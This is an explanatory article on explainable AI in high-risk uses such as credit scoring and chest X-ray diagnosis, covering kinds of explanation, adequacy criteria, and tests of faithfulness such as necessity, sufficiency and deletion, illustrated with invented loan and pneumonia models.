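# Explainable AI in high-risk decisions: adequate explanations, and the accuracy and stability of multi-modal ones

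## What kinds of explanation are there, and what are they used for?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain to people why a model produced a given output. Doctors, customers, developers and regulators all want explanations they can use, but they do not all need the same one.

Some chest X-ray software shows radiologists a probability of pneumonia and a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks the regions of the image that counted most towards that probability. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) described a research model that produces both, and commercial tools with similar displays are now routine in some hospitals. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with eleven radiologists in Thailand who use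 chest X-ray software every day. Several said they read the film and form a preliminary diagnosis before opening the software's output, then go back to the film wherever the two disagree. If the heat map marks a patch that the radiologist had passed over, the radiologist cannot tell from the probability alone whether it is early pneumonia or one of the recurring false alarms the interviewees named, such as a nipple shadow or an electrocardiogram lead.

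In the other case, from Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's creditworthiness as too low. The customer went to court over the missing explanation, and the dispute reached the EU's highest court (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). With no film to go back to, this customer would find it useful to know which personal data went into the score, whether those data were right, and what would have had to be different for the operator to agree.

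People call a use of AI high-risk when an error can seriously harm someone's health, safety or rights. Diagnosis qualifies, and so does credit scoring, because a wrong score can have far more serious consequences than being refused a phone contract.

### What a trained model computes

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet on 98,637 chest X-rays, each labelled by whether its radiology report mentioned pneumonia. Another team had extracted these labels from the reports automatically. The network passes an image through 121 layers of arithmetic and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability of pneumonia. A formula then compares that number with the label and computes a penalty. In its basic form, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability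 that the network gave to the correct label. For an X-ray labelled as pneumonia, the penalty is about 0.1 if the network's output is 0.9 and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. CheXNet also gives more weight to the penalties for pneumonia images, which are rarer. After every sixteen images, an optimisation procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and training continues until the penalty on a separate set of images stops falling.

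Nobody writes a rule such as "cloudy patch in the lower left lung means pneumonia" during this process. What the network has learned is spread across millions of parameters. Anyone with the file can read them all and, given enough years, recompute the output for a given patient by hand. This would produce a complete and correct record of the calculation, but no doctor could use it. The parameters are also the same for every patient, so a list of them cannot by itself show why one X-ray scored high and another low. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, an overview on the OECD's AI site, attributes the difficulty to the number of parameters, the stacking of layers and the non-linear way inputs combine.

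The network outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system reports "pneumonia" or the lender approves a loan. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a course for developers, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first, even though the model is the same. A person who asks "why was I refused?" may therefore be asking both why the model gave this score and why the lender chose this threshold. XAI methods mostly explain the score. The people who chose the threshold have to explain that choice themselves, because it reflects their judgment about which errors are worse.

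### How explanations differ

Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary. Rodis, Sardianos and Papadopoulos complain in a short *ERCIM News* article that authors define "explainability" and "interpretability" differently and give similar methods different names. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) found the terminology confusing enough that they defined seven terms before starting their review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. Four distinctions nevertheless recur in nearly every survey.

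**One decision or the whole model.** A local explanation concerns a single output, and a global one concerns the model's behaviour over many inputs. *xai_evals* (2025), which presents software for evaluating explanations, gives two standard examples of local explanation: a doctor wants to know why the model predicted a disease in this patient, and a lender wants to know the reasons for one person's credit score. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a common global method called permutation feature importance. The analyst takes one column of the data, such as the number of unpaid bills, shuffles its values among all the applicants, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A large drop in accuracy means that the model relies heavily on that column. Unpaid bills may still not be the reason a particular applicant was rejected, since that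 applicant may have none.

**Post hoc explanation or interpretable model.** Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), separated two questions that people tend to run together: how the model works, and what else the model can tell its users. An interpretable model answers the former directly, because a person can read its own computation as the explanation. Here is an invented one for credit. The lender computes

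z = 1 − 1.2 × (unpaid bills) + 0.3 × (years at current address)

and turns z into a probability of repayment, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). An applicant with two unpaid bills and one year at the address gets z = −1.1 and p = 0.25. The threshold is 0.5, so the lender refuses. Nothing further needs computing: the three numbers in the formula are the whole model, and anyone can see that each unpaid bill costs as much as four years at an address earn. Innani and colleagues give a medical counterpart, a model that predicts the grade of a tumour from the size of the cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of glands.

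CheXNet cannot be read this way, so its heat map is a post hoc explanation, which a separate procedure computes from the finished network. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), post hoc explanations aim to show how a model behaved in a particular case and why, without showing how it works internally. Definitions of this term also vary. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, counts any method applied after training as post hoc, including methods that inspect the network's internals. In *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rodis, Sardianos and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for methods that work from the model's output alone. Molnar's broader definition is more common, and under it nearly all heat maps in medical imaging are post hoc.

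**Form.** Explanations of the same output can take very different forms. The invented credit model is small enough to show several side by side.

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed, relative to a point of comparison. Suppose the average applicant has half an unpaid bill and four years at the address, which gives z = 1.6. The refused applicant's z is 2.7 lower, with 1.8 of the gap due to the extra bills and 0.9 to the shorter stay. Comparing the applicant with a different reference person would have given a different split. The contributions simply add up in this model, but they don't in a deep network, so methods have to approximate them.

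When the input is an image, the parts are pixels or regions, and the attribution appears as a saliency map, which is the technical name for the radiologist's heat map. It shows where in the picture the contributions lie, but not what the model identified there. A map that highlights the lower left lung fits both "there is fluid here" and "there is a cable here". Some methods therefore score concepts that a specialist would recognise, rather than pixels. In pathology, Innani and colleagues mention necrosis (dead tissue) and particular arrangements of glands.

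A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ for the output to change. Many authors add that the change should be as small as possible; *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) defines such an explanation as the minimum change to the feature values that alters the prediction. If the applicant had one unpaid bill instead of two, z would rise to 0.1 and p to 0.52, and the lender would accept. Five years at the address with the same two bills would also give z = 0.1. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, but the applicant could pay a bill this week and would have to wait four years for the other change, so somebody has to decide which one to provide. For medical images, the changed input is itself a picture, and Innani and colleagues note that it is hard to generate altered tissue images that are still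 biologically possible.

An explanation by example compares the case with other cases. The software might show the radiologist the earlier films closest to this one in the network's internal representation, with their confirmed diagnoses. Innani and colleagues point out that pathologists already work this way when they compare an ambiguous slide with familiar reference cases.

A natural-language explanation is a written reason. One of the AI developers whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed wanted the software to write something like a miniature radiology report, mentioning "a diffuse haziness in the right lung, suggestive of pneumonia". According to Rodis, Sardianos and Papadopoulos, developers usually collect reasons that people have written for a set of cases and train an explanation module to produce similar ones. The module thus learns what a person would say about such a case,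 so its explanation may be faithful (it reports what the output depended on) or only plausible (people find it convincing).

It is doubtful that a confidence score belongs on this list, because it indicates how likely the output is to be right but gives no reason for it. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2026), nevertheless includes confidence ratings among the forms of explainability in medical imaging, next to heat maps, prototypes and counterfactuals. The radiologists in Thailand also valued such ratings, but one developer in the same interviews warned that a high confidence score does not guarantee that the heat map points to the right place.

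**One modality or several.** A modality is one kind of data: an image, a text, a table, a series of measurements over time. The phrase "multi-modal explanation" has two meanings, and authors do not always say which they intend. It can mean an explanation that comes in several forms, such as a heat map together with a written reason. It can also mean an explanation of a model that takes in several modalities, whatever form the explanation itself has. Rodis and colleagues lay the possibilities out in a grid, with these examples:

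| | Explanation in one modality | Explanation in several modalities |
|---|---|---|
| **Model takes one modality** | A model names the species of a bird in a photograph; a sentence gives the reason | A model classifies a photograph; a heat map and a written reason go with the result |
| **Model takes several modalities** | A model answers a written question about a picture; a heat map marks the relevant part of the picture | The same task, with a heat map and a written reason |

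The explanations in the right-hand column are multi-modal in the first sense, and those in the bottom row are multi-modal in the second. Rodis and colleagues also count the bird example as multi-modal, because the input is a picture and the explanation is text. But it fits neither sense, and most readers would not expect it to be called multi-modal.

The distinction matters in medicine, where a diagnosis seldom rests on an image alone. Rodis and colleagues cite a system that diagnoses skin lesions from a photograph and facts such as the patient's age and gender. Its developers explain the photograph with a heat map and the facts with feature attributions, so the system is multi-modal in both senses. Two separate explanations can miss how the inputs work together. Rajpurkar and colleagues give an example from radiology, where the same abnormality on a film should be called pneumonia if the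 patient has a fever and a cough, but given a less specific name otherwise. The diagnosis depends on both the film and the history. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) centrally criticizes techniques built for one modality at a time because they do not account for interactions between modalities.

### What people use explanations for

The most immediate use of an explanation is to catch a wrong output before it does harm. For example, a radiologist might recheck a chest film because the heat map marks an unexpected spot, typically with about thirty others to read that day. An explanation can help catch errors only if it looks different when the model is wrong than when it is right.

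Developers use explanations to debug models. They have more time than the radiologist and can look for patterns across thousands of cases. Innani and colleagues list pen marks on the slide, folds, and the signature of a particular scanner as things a pathology model may rely on instead of tissue. If the heat maps repeatedly highlight pen marks, the developer should clean the data and retrain the model, even if every prediction in the set was correct.

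A person needs grounds to contest a decision. The Austrian customer might find that a debt in the file belonged to someone else, or that the score used information it should not have. Professionals contest outputs too. Innani and colleagues describe a pathologist who overrides the software's grade for a prostate tumour and records the disagreement in the report, which triggers a review.

When software has contributed to a diagnosis, patients may also want to know why their doctor proposes a treatment. Lago and colleagues list communication with patients as one possible purpose of explanations. Patients will rarely see the heat map and would get little from it, so the doctor has to understand it correctly and explain it in words.

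Auditors and regulators examine a system from outside, often long after the individual decisions. They may want a global explanation of a credit model to see which kinds of data drive its scores, and local explanations for a sample of refusals. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes outcome-based explanations, which tell a person what happened in a particular decision, from process-based ones, which describe how an organisation governed the system while designing and running it. A heat map or a list of attributions can contribute to an outcome-based explanation. Auditors and regulators also want process-based explanations, which no explanation method produces and which have to come from the organisation's own records.

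## What makes an explanation adequate?

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on what someone asked, what they already know and what they mean to do with the answer. An explanation that satisfies a bank's auditor may be useless to a person whose loan the bank refused. Philosophers and psychologists studied this in explanations between people long before explainable AI (XAI) existed. Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 of their publications in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* because he thought that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuition of what a good explanation is. He argued that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it helps a layperson.

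### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller's main finding is that people who ask why an event happened generally want to know why it happened rather than something else, usually something they had expected. The philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) called the event that happened the fact and the one that didn't the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, even though the right answer depends on it. For example, if someone asks "Why did Elizabeth open the door?", "because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either choice.

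A foil also shortens the answer. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" need only mention the six legs, while a complete account would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger. When a user names no foil, the designer has to ask for one or guess it, because Lipton showed that the fallback question, "why beetle rather than not beetle?", calls for all the causes again.

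Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, think that not every why-question has a hidden foil, because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole chain of causes. They sort contrastive questions by whether the contrast is in the property (why did the bank refuse me rather than approve me?), the object (why refuse me and approve my neighbour?) or the time (why refuse me now, after approving me last year?). The dispute matters little here, because someone who challenges a refusal nearly always has another outcome in mind.

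People also explain selectively: every event has a long chain of causes, and they pick the one or two that matter to the listener. Miller adds that probabilities alone make weak explanations. An applicant told that "most applicants with your profile default" still doesn't know what is wrong with the profile. Miller also doesn't count a printout of the whole causal chain inside a model as an explanation, though an expert might build one from it.

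A refused applicant and a developer can therefore ask the same question about the same score and need different answers. The applicant's foil is approval, so she needs to know the few differences between her file and one that the bank would have approved, preferably ones she can change. If the developer has noticed that last month's version of the model would have approved her, his foil is the old output. His answer may be a batch of mislabelled training records, which would not help the applicant.

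Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out another ambiguity, between why the system denied someone credit and why that person is not creditworthy. A model may use years at the current address because this correlates with repayment, which does not imply that moving house makes people default. An applicant whose refusal letter mentions her time at her address may well take it as a judgement on how she lives.

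Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, include the reader in their definition of an explanation. They split an explanation into evidence taken from the model, such as a set of feature attributions, and an interpretation that gives the evidence meaning and so answers a why-question. They also quote Mueller and colleagues, who describe explanation as an interaction between the material and the recipient's knowledge, situation and goals, rather than a property of a text or diagram. On this view, nobody can judge a heat map adequate before knowing who will use it and for what.

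### From several lists of criteria to one

If adequacy is a relation, a list of criteria has to leave room for the people involved. The best-known list comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for which Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these requirements:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, of whatever quality.
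- Meaningful: the intended recipients understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system generated the output, which makes them faithful.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough. A program that identifies birds should answer a picture of an apple by reporting that it found no bird.

Explanation accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the decision. For example, a bank can faithfully explain a mistaken refusal. Explanation accuracy can also conflict with meaningfulness, since a detailed explanation may be faithful but unreadable. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which rightly omits all the meteorology because people must act at once.

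Krutský, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI*, try to set out how much each property of an explanation should matter to each party. They condense seventeen properties from earlier work into six: faithfulness, robustness, intuitiveness (lay people can understand the explanation), verifiability (experts can compare it with what they know), actionability and scalability. They then match these to the high-risk areas of the EU AI Act and to four roles. Faithfulness matters for everyone. The person subject to a decision also needs intuitiveness and actionability, while an auditor needs verifiability and scalability. For loans and other access to services, they stress verifiability and actionability. They illustrate the scheme with one case, a school considering software to catch cheating students, but did not test whether choosing methods this way leads to better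 explanations.

They define verifiability as comparability with expert knowledge, but in places they also include agreement with that knowledge. A faithful explanation of a faulty model should conflict with what experts know, because that conflict is how experts discover the fault.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of an explanation's quality into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, real people do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the explanation, and the researcher measures whether they catch more errors. An important baseline is how much an explanation from another person would help. A human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or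 work out what would have to change for the output to change. Picking the better explanation mostly measures plausibility, so the prediction tasks are more informative about understanding. A functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy for quality, such as the number of factors in the explanation, which is reasonable only if earlier experiments have shown that people do better with fewer factors.

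Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the test of an explanation should match the claim made for it, so a researcher who claims an explanation helps doctors should test it with doctors. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining language models, found that this kind of test, called application-grounded evaluation, was rare in its field because it takes so much time and each result applies to only one use.

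The criteria overlap enough to merge into a working list. Martens and colleagues catalogue seven ways in which explanations go wrong, which can help check the list.

| Criterion | What it requires | Phillips and colleagues | Krutský and colleagues | Faults in Martens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Correctly reports what the output depended on | Explanation accuracy | Faithfulness | Unfaithful |
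| Relevant to the question | Addresses the contrast the person has in mind | Part of "meaningful" | Covered by the choice of role | Irrelevant, unnecessary |
| Intelligible | This recipient can understand it in the time available | Meaningful | Intuitiveness | Incoherent |
| Enough for the intended action | The recipient can go on to do what they wanted it for | Part of "meaningful" | Actionability, verifiability | Irrelevant (too little detail) |
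| Stable | Changes little when the output stays nearly the same | No equivalent | Robustness | Unstable |
| Open about its limits | The recipient learns when it stops holding and what it omits | Knowledge limits, but of the system | Partly in faithfulness | Cherry-picked |

The working list omits scalability because it concerns the resources a method needs, not the quality of a given explanation. It also omits "revealing", the remaining fault in the catalogue. A bank that names the exact income at which it would have approved a loan gives away a trade secret. That may be a reason to withhold the explanation, but it does not make the explanation worse.

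### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a bank uses an enlarged version of the invented credit formula:

z = 1 − 1.2 × (unpaid bills) + 0.3 × (years at current address) + 0.5 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 0.1 × (loan in thousands of euros) + 0.2 × (years in current job) − 0.4 × (other credit applications in the past six months)

As before, z determines p, the probability of repayment. The bank approves a loan when p is at least 0.5, which means when z is at least 0. The applicant has two unpaid bills, has lived at her address for a year, earns €2,400 a month and has been in her job for three years. She wants €10,000 and has applied for credit twice elsewhere in recent months. Her z is −1.1 and her p is 0.25, so the bank refuses. It could write to her in any of these ways:

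- Full formula: "z = 1 − 2.4 + 0.3 + 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.8 = −1.1, so p = 0.25. We approve at 0.5." The letter includes the formula above.
- Top three factors: "The main reasons for your low score were your unpaid bills, your short time at your address and your recent credit applications."
- Counterfactual: "If you had had one unpaid bill instead of two, we would have approved the loan."

To find the top three factors, the bank compared her with the same average applicant as before, who has 0.5 unpaid bills and four years at the address. This applicant also has an income of €2,800, a loan of €8,000, five years in the job and 0.5 recent applications, which gives a z of 3.0. Her z differs from this by 4.1. Unpaid bills again account for 1.8 of the difference and time at the address for 0.9, while recent applications account for 0.6. Her job, income and loan account for the remaining 0.8.

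All three letters are faithful, because the model is simple enough for the bank to calculate everything exactly. They differ on the other criteria.

The applicant asks why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and what she can do. The full formula contains the answer, but most people could not work it out. The list of factors is easy to read, but it explains the gap of 4.1 between her and the average applicant, when she needed to make up only 1.1 to be approved. She cannot tell from it that paying one bill would have been enough. The counterfactual explains the difference between refusal and approval, and it is true, since one fewer unpaid bill again brings her z to 0.1, just enough for approval.

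She would still be unwise to act on the counterfactual. If she pays one bill and reapplies next month, the refused application counts as a third recent one, her z is −0.3, and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual is also unstable. If her income had been €250 lower, her p would have been almost the same (0.23 instead of 0.25), but paying one bill would no longer have been enough. Krutský and colleagues do not include robustness among the properties they stress for people in her position, and this example suggests that they should.

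The bank's auditor wants to know why the bank refused her and approved another applicant whose file is identical except for five years at the address instead of one. With the formula, the auditor can see that the four extra years added 1.2 to the other applicant's score, and can ask whether the bank is penalising people who recently arrived in the country. The list for the refused applicant includes the address but does not compare the two people. The counterfactual does not mention the address, although "if you had lived at your address for five years" would also have been true. Martens and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a bank sends an applicant a counterfactual about income, job tenure and loan size but withholds the one showing that she would have got the loan if she were a man.

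The developer wants to know why last month's version would have approved her, so he needs both the old and new formulas. Comparing them shows which weight changed, but he still has to check the training data to find out why. A list of factors from each version could at least show him where to start looking.

| | Full formula | Top three factors | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
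| Relevant | Auditor: yes. Applicant, developer: partly | Partly for all three | Applicant: yes. Auditor, developer: no |
| Intelligible | Auditor, developer: yes. Applicant: no | Yes for all three | Yes for all three |
| Enough for the action | Auditor: yes, for these two files. Developer: no. Applicant: only with help | Developer: as a lead. Applicant, auditor: no | No for all three |
| Stable when her income is €250 lower | Yes | Yes | No |
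| Open about its limits | No | No | No |

The entries for intelligibility are guesses until someone tests the letters on people. Many of the other problems are easy to fix. The letter could read, "If you pay both bills and nothing else in your file changes, our present model would approve you next month." This accounts for the extra application (z = 0.9, p = 0.71), still holds if income is somewhat lower, and states its limits. It would meet every criterion for the applicant but would still be of no use to the auditor.

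### Can one method serve every task?

If three readers of one small formula need three different things, one method is unlikely to suit all models and uses. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that none does. She finds the same pattern in several families of methods. Researchers present a method on simple examples, others find that it fails in more careful tests, and later tests give conflicting results about which variant works and when.

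One of her cases concerns methods that identify which part of a graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms and bonds, led to a model's prediction. One team found that a method called SubgraphX did best on artificial data, while methods based on gradients (how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input) did best on three real datasets. Another team compared methods on ten real datasets and drew up a decision tree for choosing among them, but when they tried it on a new dataset, the best method was not in the tree. The tests used to compare methods also have problems. For example, if either of two patterns is enough to trigger a model's output and a molecule contains both, deleting one leaves the output unchanged, so a deletion test rates both as unimportant.

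Better tests might settle such disputes, but Chaszczewicz also cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues that rules out a general guarantee for a large class of feature attributions. It covers methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline output, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each. Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, belong to this class. People who use such scores to find out how to change a decision, or whether a model relies on something irrelevant, cannot in general count on doing better than random guessing, although the theorem does not rule out success on particular kinds of model. The scores can mislead even for the loan formula, where an applicant who earns exactly the average of €2,800 gets an attribution of zero for income, although another €1,000 a month would raise z by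 0.5.

Chaszczewicz wants researchers either to derive a method's guarantees from a specific task or to develop and test the method in that task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had hoped that results from one task could carry over to similar ones. They imagined a large table recording how well each method performs on each real task. Researchers could use it to learn which tasks resemble each other, for instance because both demand a quick decision about a single case. A method that worked on one would then probably work on the other. They admitted that the table would be expensive, since every cell needs an experiment in a real application.

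Even those experiments can produce conflicting findings. Chaszczewicz describes two studies in which the same group of experts looked for credit card fraud. Explanations improved the results in one study but made no significant difference in the other, which had a slightly different set-up.

Defenders of general-purpose tools can reply that a method used for exploration does not have to meet as high a standard. Chaszczewicz herself grants that explanations without guarantees can be useful, as long as nobody trusts them. For example, a developer who sees "years at the address" in hundreds of lists of factors can retrain the model without that column and measure what happens. The evidence then comes from the retraining, and the developer loses only an afternoon if the lists were misleading.

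This is a good defence of using such tools to generate suspicions. It is much weaker when a tool raises none, because a developer may then assume the model is sound, and under the theorem there is no guarantee that the tool will find irrelevant features. Someone would also need to compare the lists with reading a random sample of wrong decisions to learn which finds more faults, so exploration is another task that needs its own test.

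The applicant cannot retrain the model. If she treats the third factor on her list as advice and does not apply for credit for six months, her z rises only to −0.05, even with the extra six months at her address and in her job, and the bank refuses her again.

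## How does a faithful explanation differ from a plausible one?

The bank's three letters were easy to check because anyone can compare them with a short formula. A deep network offers no such formula. Take an invented pneumonia model whose developer trained it on films from two hospitals. Radiographers at each hospital place a lettered metal marker at the edge of the film, and the letters differ. One hospital treats much sicker patients, so most films with its marker carry the label "pneumonia", and the network can lower its penalty by detecting the marker. A new film from that hospital shows the marker and an opacity, a pale patch where the lung should look dark. The developer edits the film in several ways and records the model's output:

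| Hospital marker | Lung opacity | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.90 |
| Present | Removed | 0.85 |
| Removed | Present | 0.30 |
| Removed | Removed | 0.25 |

The marker adds 0.60 to the model's probability of pneumonia, and the opacity adds only 0.05. But a radiologist who asked why the model reported pneumonia would probably accept "because of the opacity" as an explanation.

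The usual definitions of plausible and faithful explanations come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The explanation "the opacity" is plausible but mostly unfaithful, while "the marker" is faithful but a radiologist might take it for a software fault.

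### Why nobody can tell by looking

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's opinion of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful. A radiologist can compare a heat map with what she knows about pneumonia, but she can't compare it with what the network did, because she is using the map to find that out.

Nobody can write an answer key for faithfulness. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven collections of texts, including film reviews and reports of clinical trials, in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Researchers can measure how far a model's highlighted passages overlap with the marked ones, but DeYoung and colleagues point out that this measures plausibility, so they added separate tests for faithfulness. The human-marked passages mislead most when the model is wrong, because they show reasons for the correct answer, while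 a faithful explanation has to give the model's reasons for the incorrect one.

An explanation can also help people work better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

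This argument still allows some experiments with people. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's prediction task, the researcher scores volunteers' predictions against what the model actually did, so their opinion of the explanation doesn't affect the score. Jacovi and Goldberg count this task among the existing tests of faithfulness. The task needs a comparison group that doesn't see the explanation, since many outputs are easy to guess from the input.

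Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. An absurd explanation would give the judge reason to doubt the prediction, but if the explanation looks sensible, the judge will probably inquire no further. Similarly, a radiologist who has read "the opacity" has no reason to suspect that the model relied on the marker until the hospital resells the software to a clinic with different markers, where a film with a real opacity may score 0.30.

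Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation is much shorter than the computation it explains, so it omits something, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers kept finding such inputs and declaring one method after another unfaithful. They expected this to go on forever, and called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They preferred to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or a particular group of inputs, but left open how faithful it needs to be. "The marker" is slightly unfaithful because it omits the 0.05 from the opacity, but a developer could safely act on it.

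### Faithful explanations that people misread

A few months later, the same two researchers argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that faithfulness was not enough. They studied text classifiers in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor produces the output from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor received no other input.

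Jacovi and Goldberg invented a film review to show what can go wrong: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews in the training data, and that the selector has learned to imitate the passages people mark as reasons. People would avoid marking "Iran", so the selector may pass on "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already led it to classify the review as negative. The predictor would then receive only "disappointed", but the output would have been positive if the film had been about Hawaii.

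The position of the highlights can also reveal the answer, for instance if a selector highlights the start of positive reviews and the end of negative ones. To test whether positions carry such information in real systems, the researchers trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system and a set of film reviews, it was 69% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. For other systems and texts, it beat guessing by anywhere from almost nothing to about 17 percentage points. The researchers concede that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions.

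Their remedy is to run the model on the full text, then select some words and check that the model gives the same output for those words alone. Readers can then treat the words as part of the evidence for the output. But "disappointed" might well pass this check, and the reader would still not learn about the effect of "Iran". Finding that effect requires removing "Iran" and running the model again.

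### Removing and keeping the reason

Write s(x) for the model's score for the output in question, given the input x, and R for the parts of the input that the explanation names. The necessity test, which DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness, removes R:

necessity = s(x) − s(x without R)

If the output depended on R, this drop should be large. The sufficiency test removes everything else:

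sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If R was enough for the output, this drop should be small, so a low number is the good result.

| Explanation | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The opacity" | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| "The marker" | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 |

Both tests favour the marker. They have to agree here because, with only two parts, removing one is the same as keeping the other. With three parts they can disagree. Suppose another film shows a marker, an opacity and a chest drain, and another model gives it a score of 0.90. By sufficiency, the marker is the better explanation, since the score falls to 0.80 when only the marker is kept and to 0.30 when only the opacity is kept. By necessity, the opacity is better, since removing it lowers the score to 0.80, while removing the marker lowers it only to 0.85.

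Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals are possible between several common tests, and they don't attribute them to measurement error. The explanation "the marker" could mean that the output depended on the marker or that the marker was enough to produce it, and these are different claims about the model. Testers therefore have to decide what the explanation claims before they choose a test, and that depends on how people will use it. A radiologist who wants to know whether the finding would hold without the marker needs the necessity test.

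Researchers still use both tests on language models. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) adopts them because they require little computation and because Chan and colleagues, who compared them with four other measures in 2022, found that these two favoured more faithful explanations.

A saliency map ranks every pixel, so there is no single R to remove. *RISE* (2018) sets out a procedure for this case, the deletion test:

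1. Record the model's score for the whole image.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to zero, a fixed number at a time, and record the score after each step.
3. When no pixels are left, plot the scores against the fraction removed and compute the area under the curve.

The insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) explains that a good map makes the score rise steeply during insertion, which gives a large area under the curve, and fall steeply during deletion, which gives a small one.

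In the pneumonia example, the deletion test can be simplified to two steps, removing the marker and the opacity in the order the map ranks them. A map that ranks the marker first gives scores of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25, with an area under the curve of 0.44. A map that ranks the opacity first gives 0.90, 0.85 and 0.25, with an area of 0.71. The marker-first map does better because a lower area is better for deletion. It also does better for insertion, where the two areas swap and a higher area is better.

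These curves can show that a ranking is wrong, but not that the sizes of the attributions are wrong. A method that assigns 0.06 to the marker and 0.05 to the opacity gets the same curves as one that assigns the correct values, 0.60 and 0.05. Infidelity, another measure discussed by Shanklin and colleagues, does test the sizes. The tester removes various parts of the input, adds up the attributions of the removed parts, and compares the total with the actual drop in the score. Infidelity is the average squared difference. Over the three possible removals (the marker, the opacity, or both), it is 0 for the correct attributions and about 0.19 for the incorrect ones.

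### Images unlike anything in training

A serious weakness of all these tests is that they give the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and nobody knows how it should behave on them. Removed pixels have to be replaced with something. Zeros produce a black patch, which looks like air on a chest X-ray. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, considered average colours, random noise, blurring and software that paints over the gap, and found no theoretical reason to regard any of them as neutral. Deleting words from a sentence leaves broken text. When the score drops, the tester can't tell whether the cause was the loss of evidence the model used or just the strangeness of the input.

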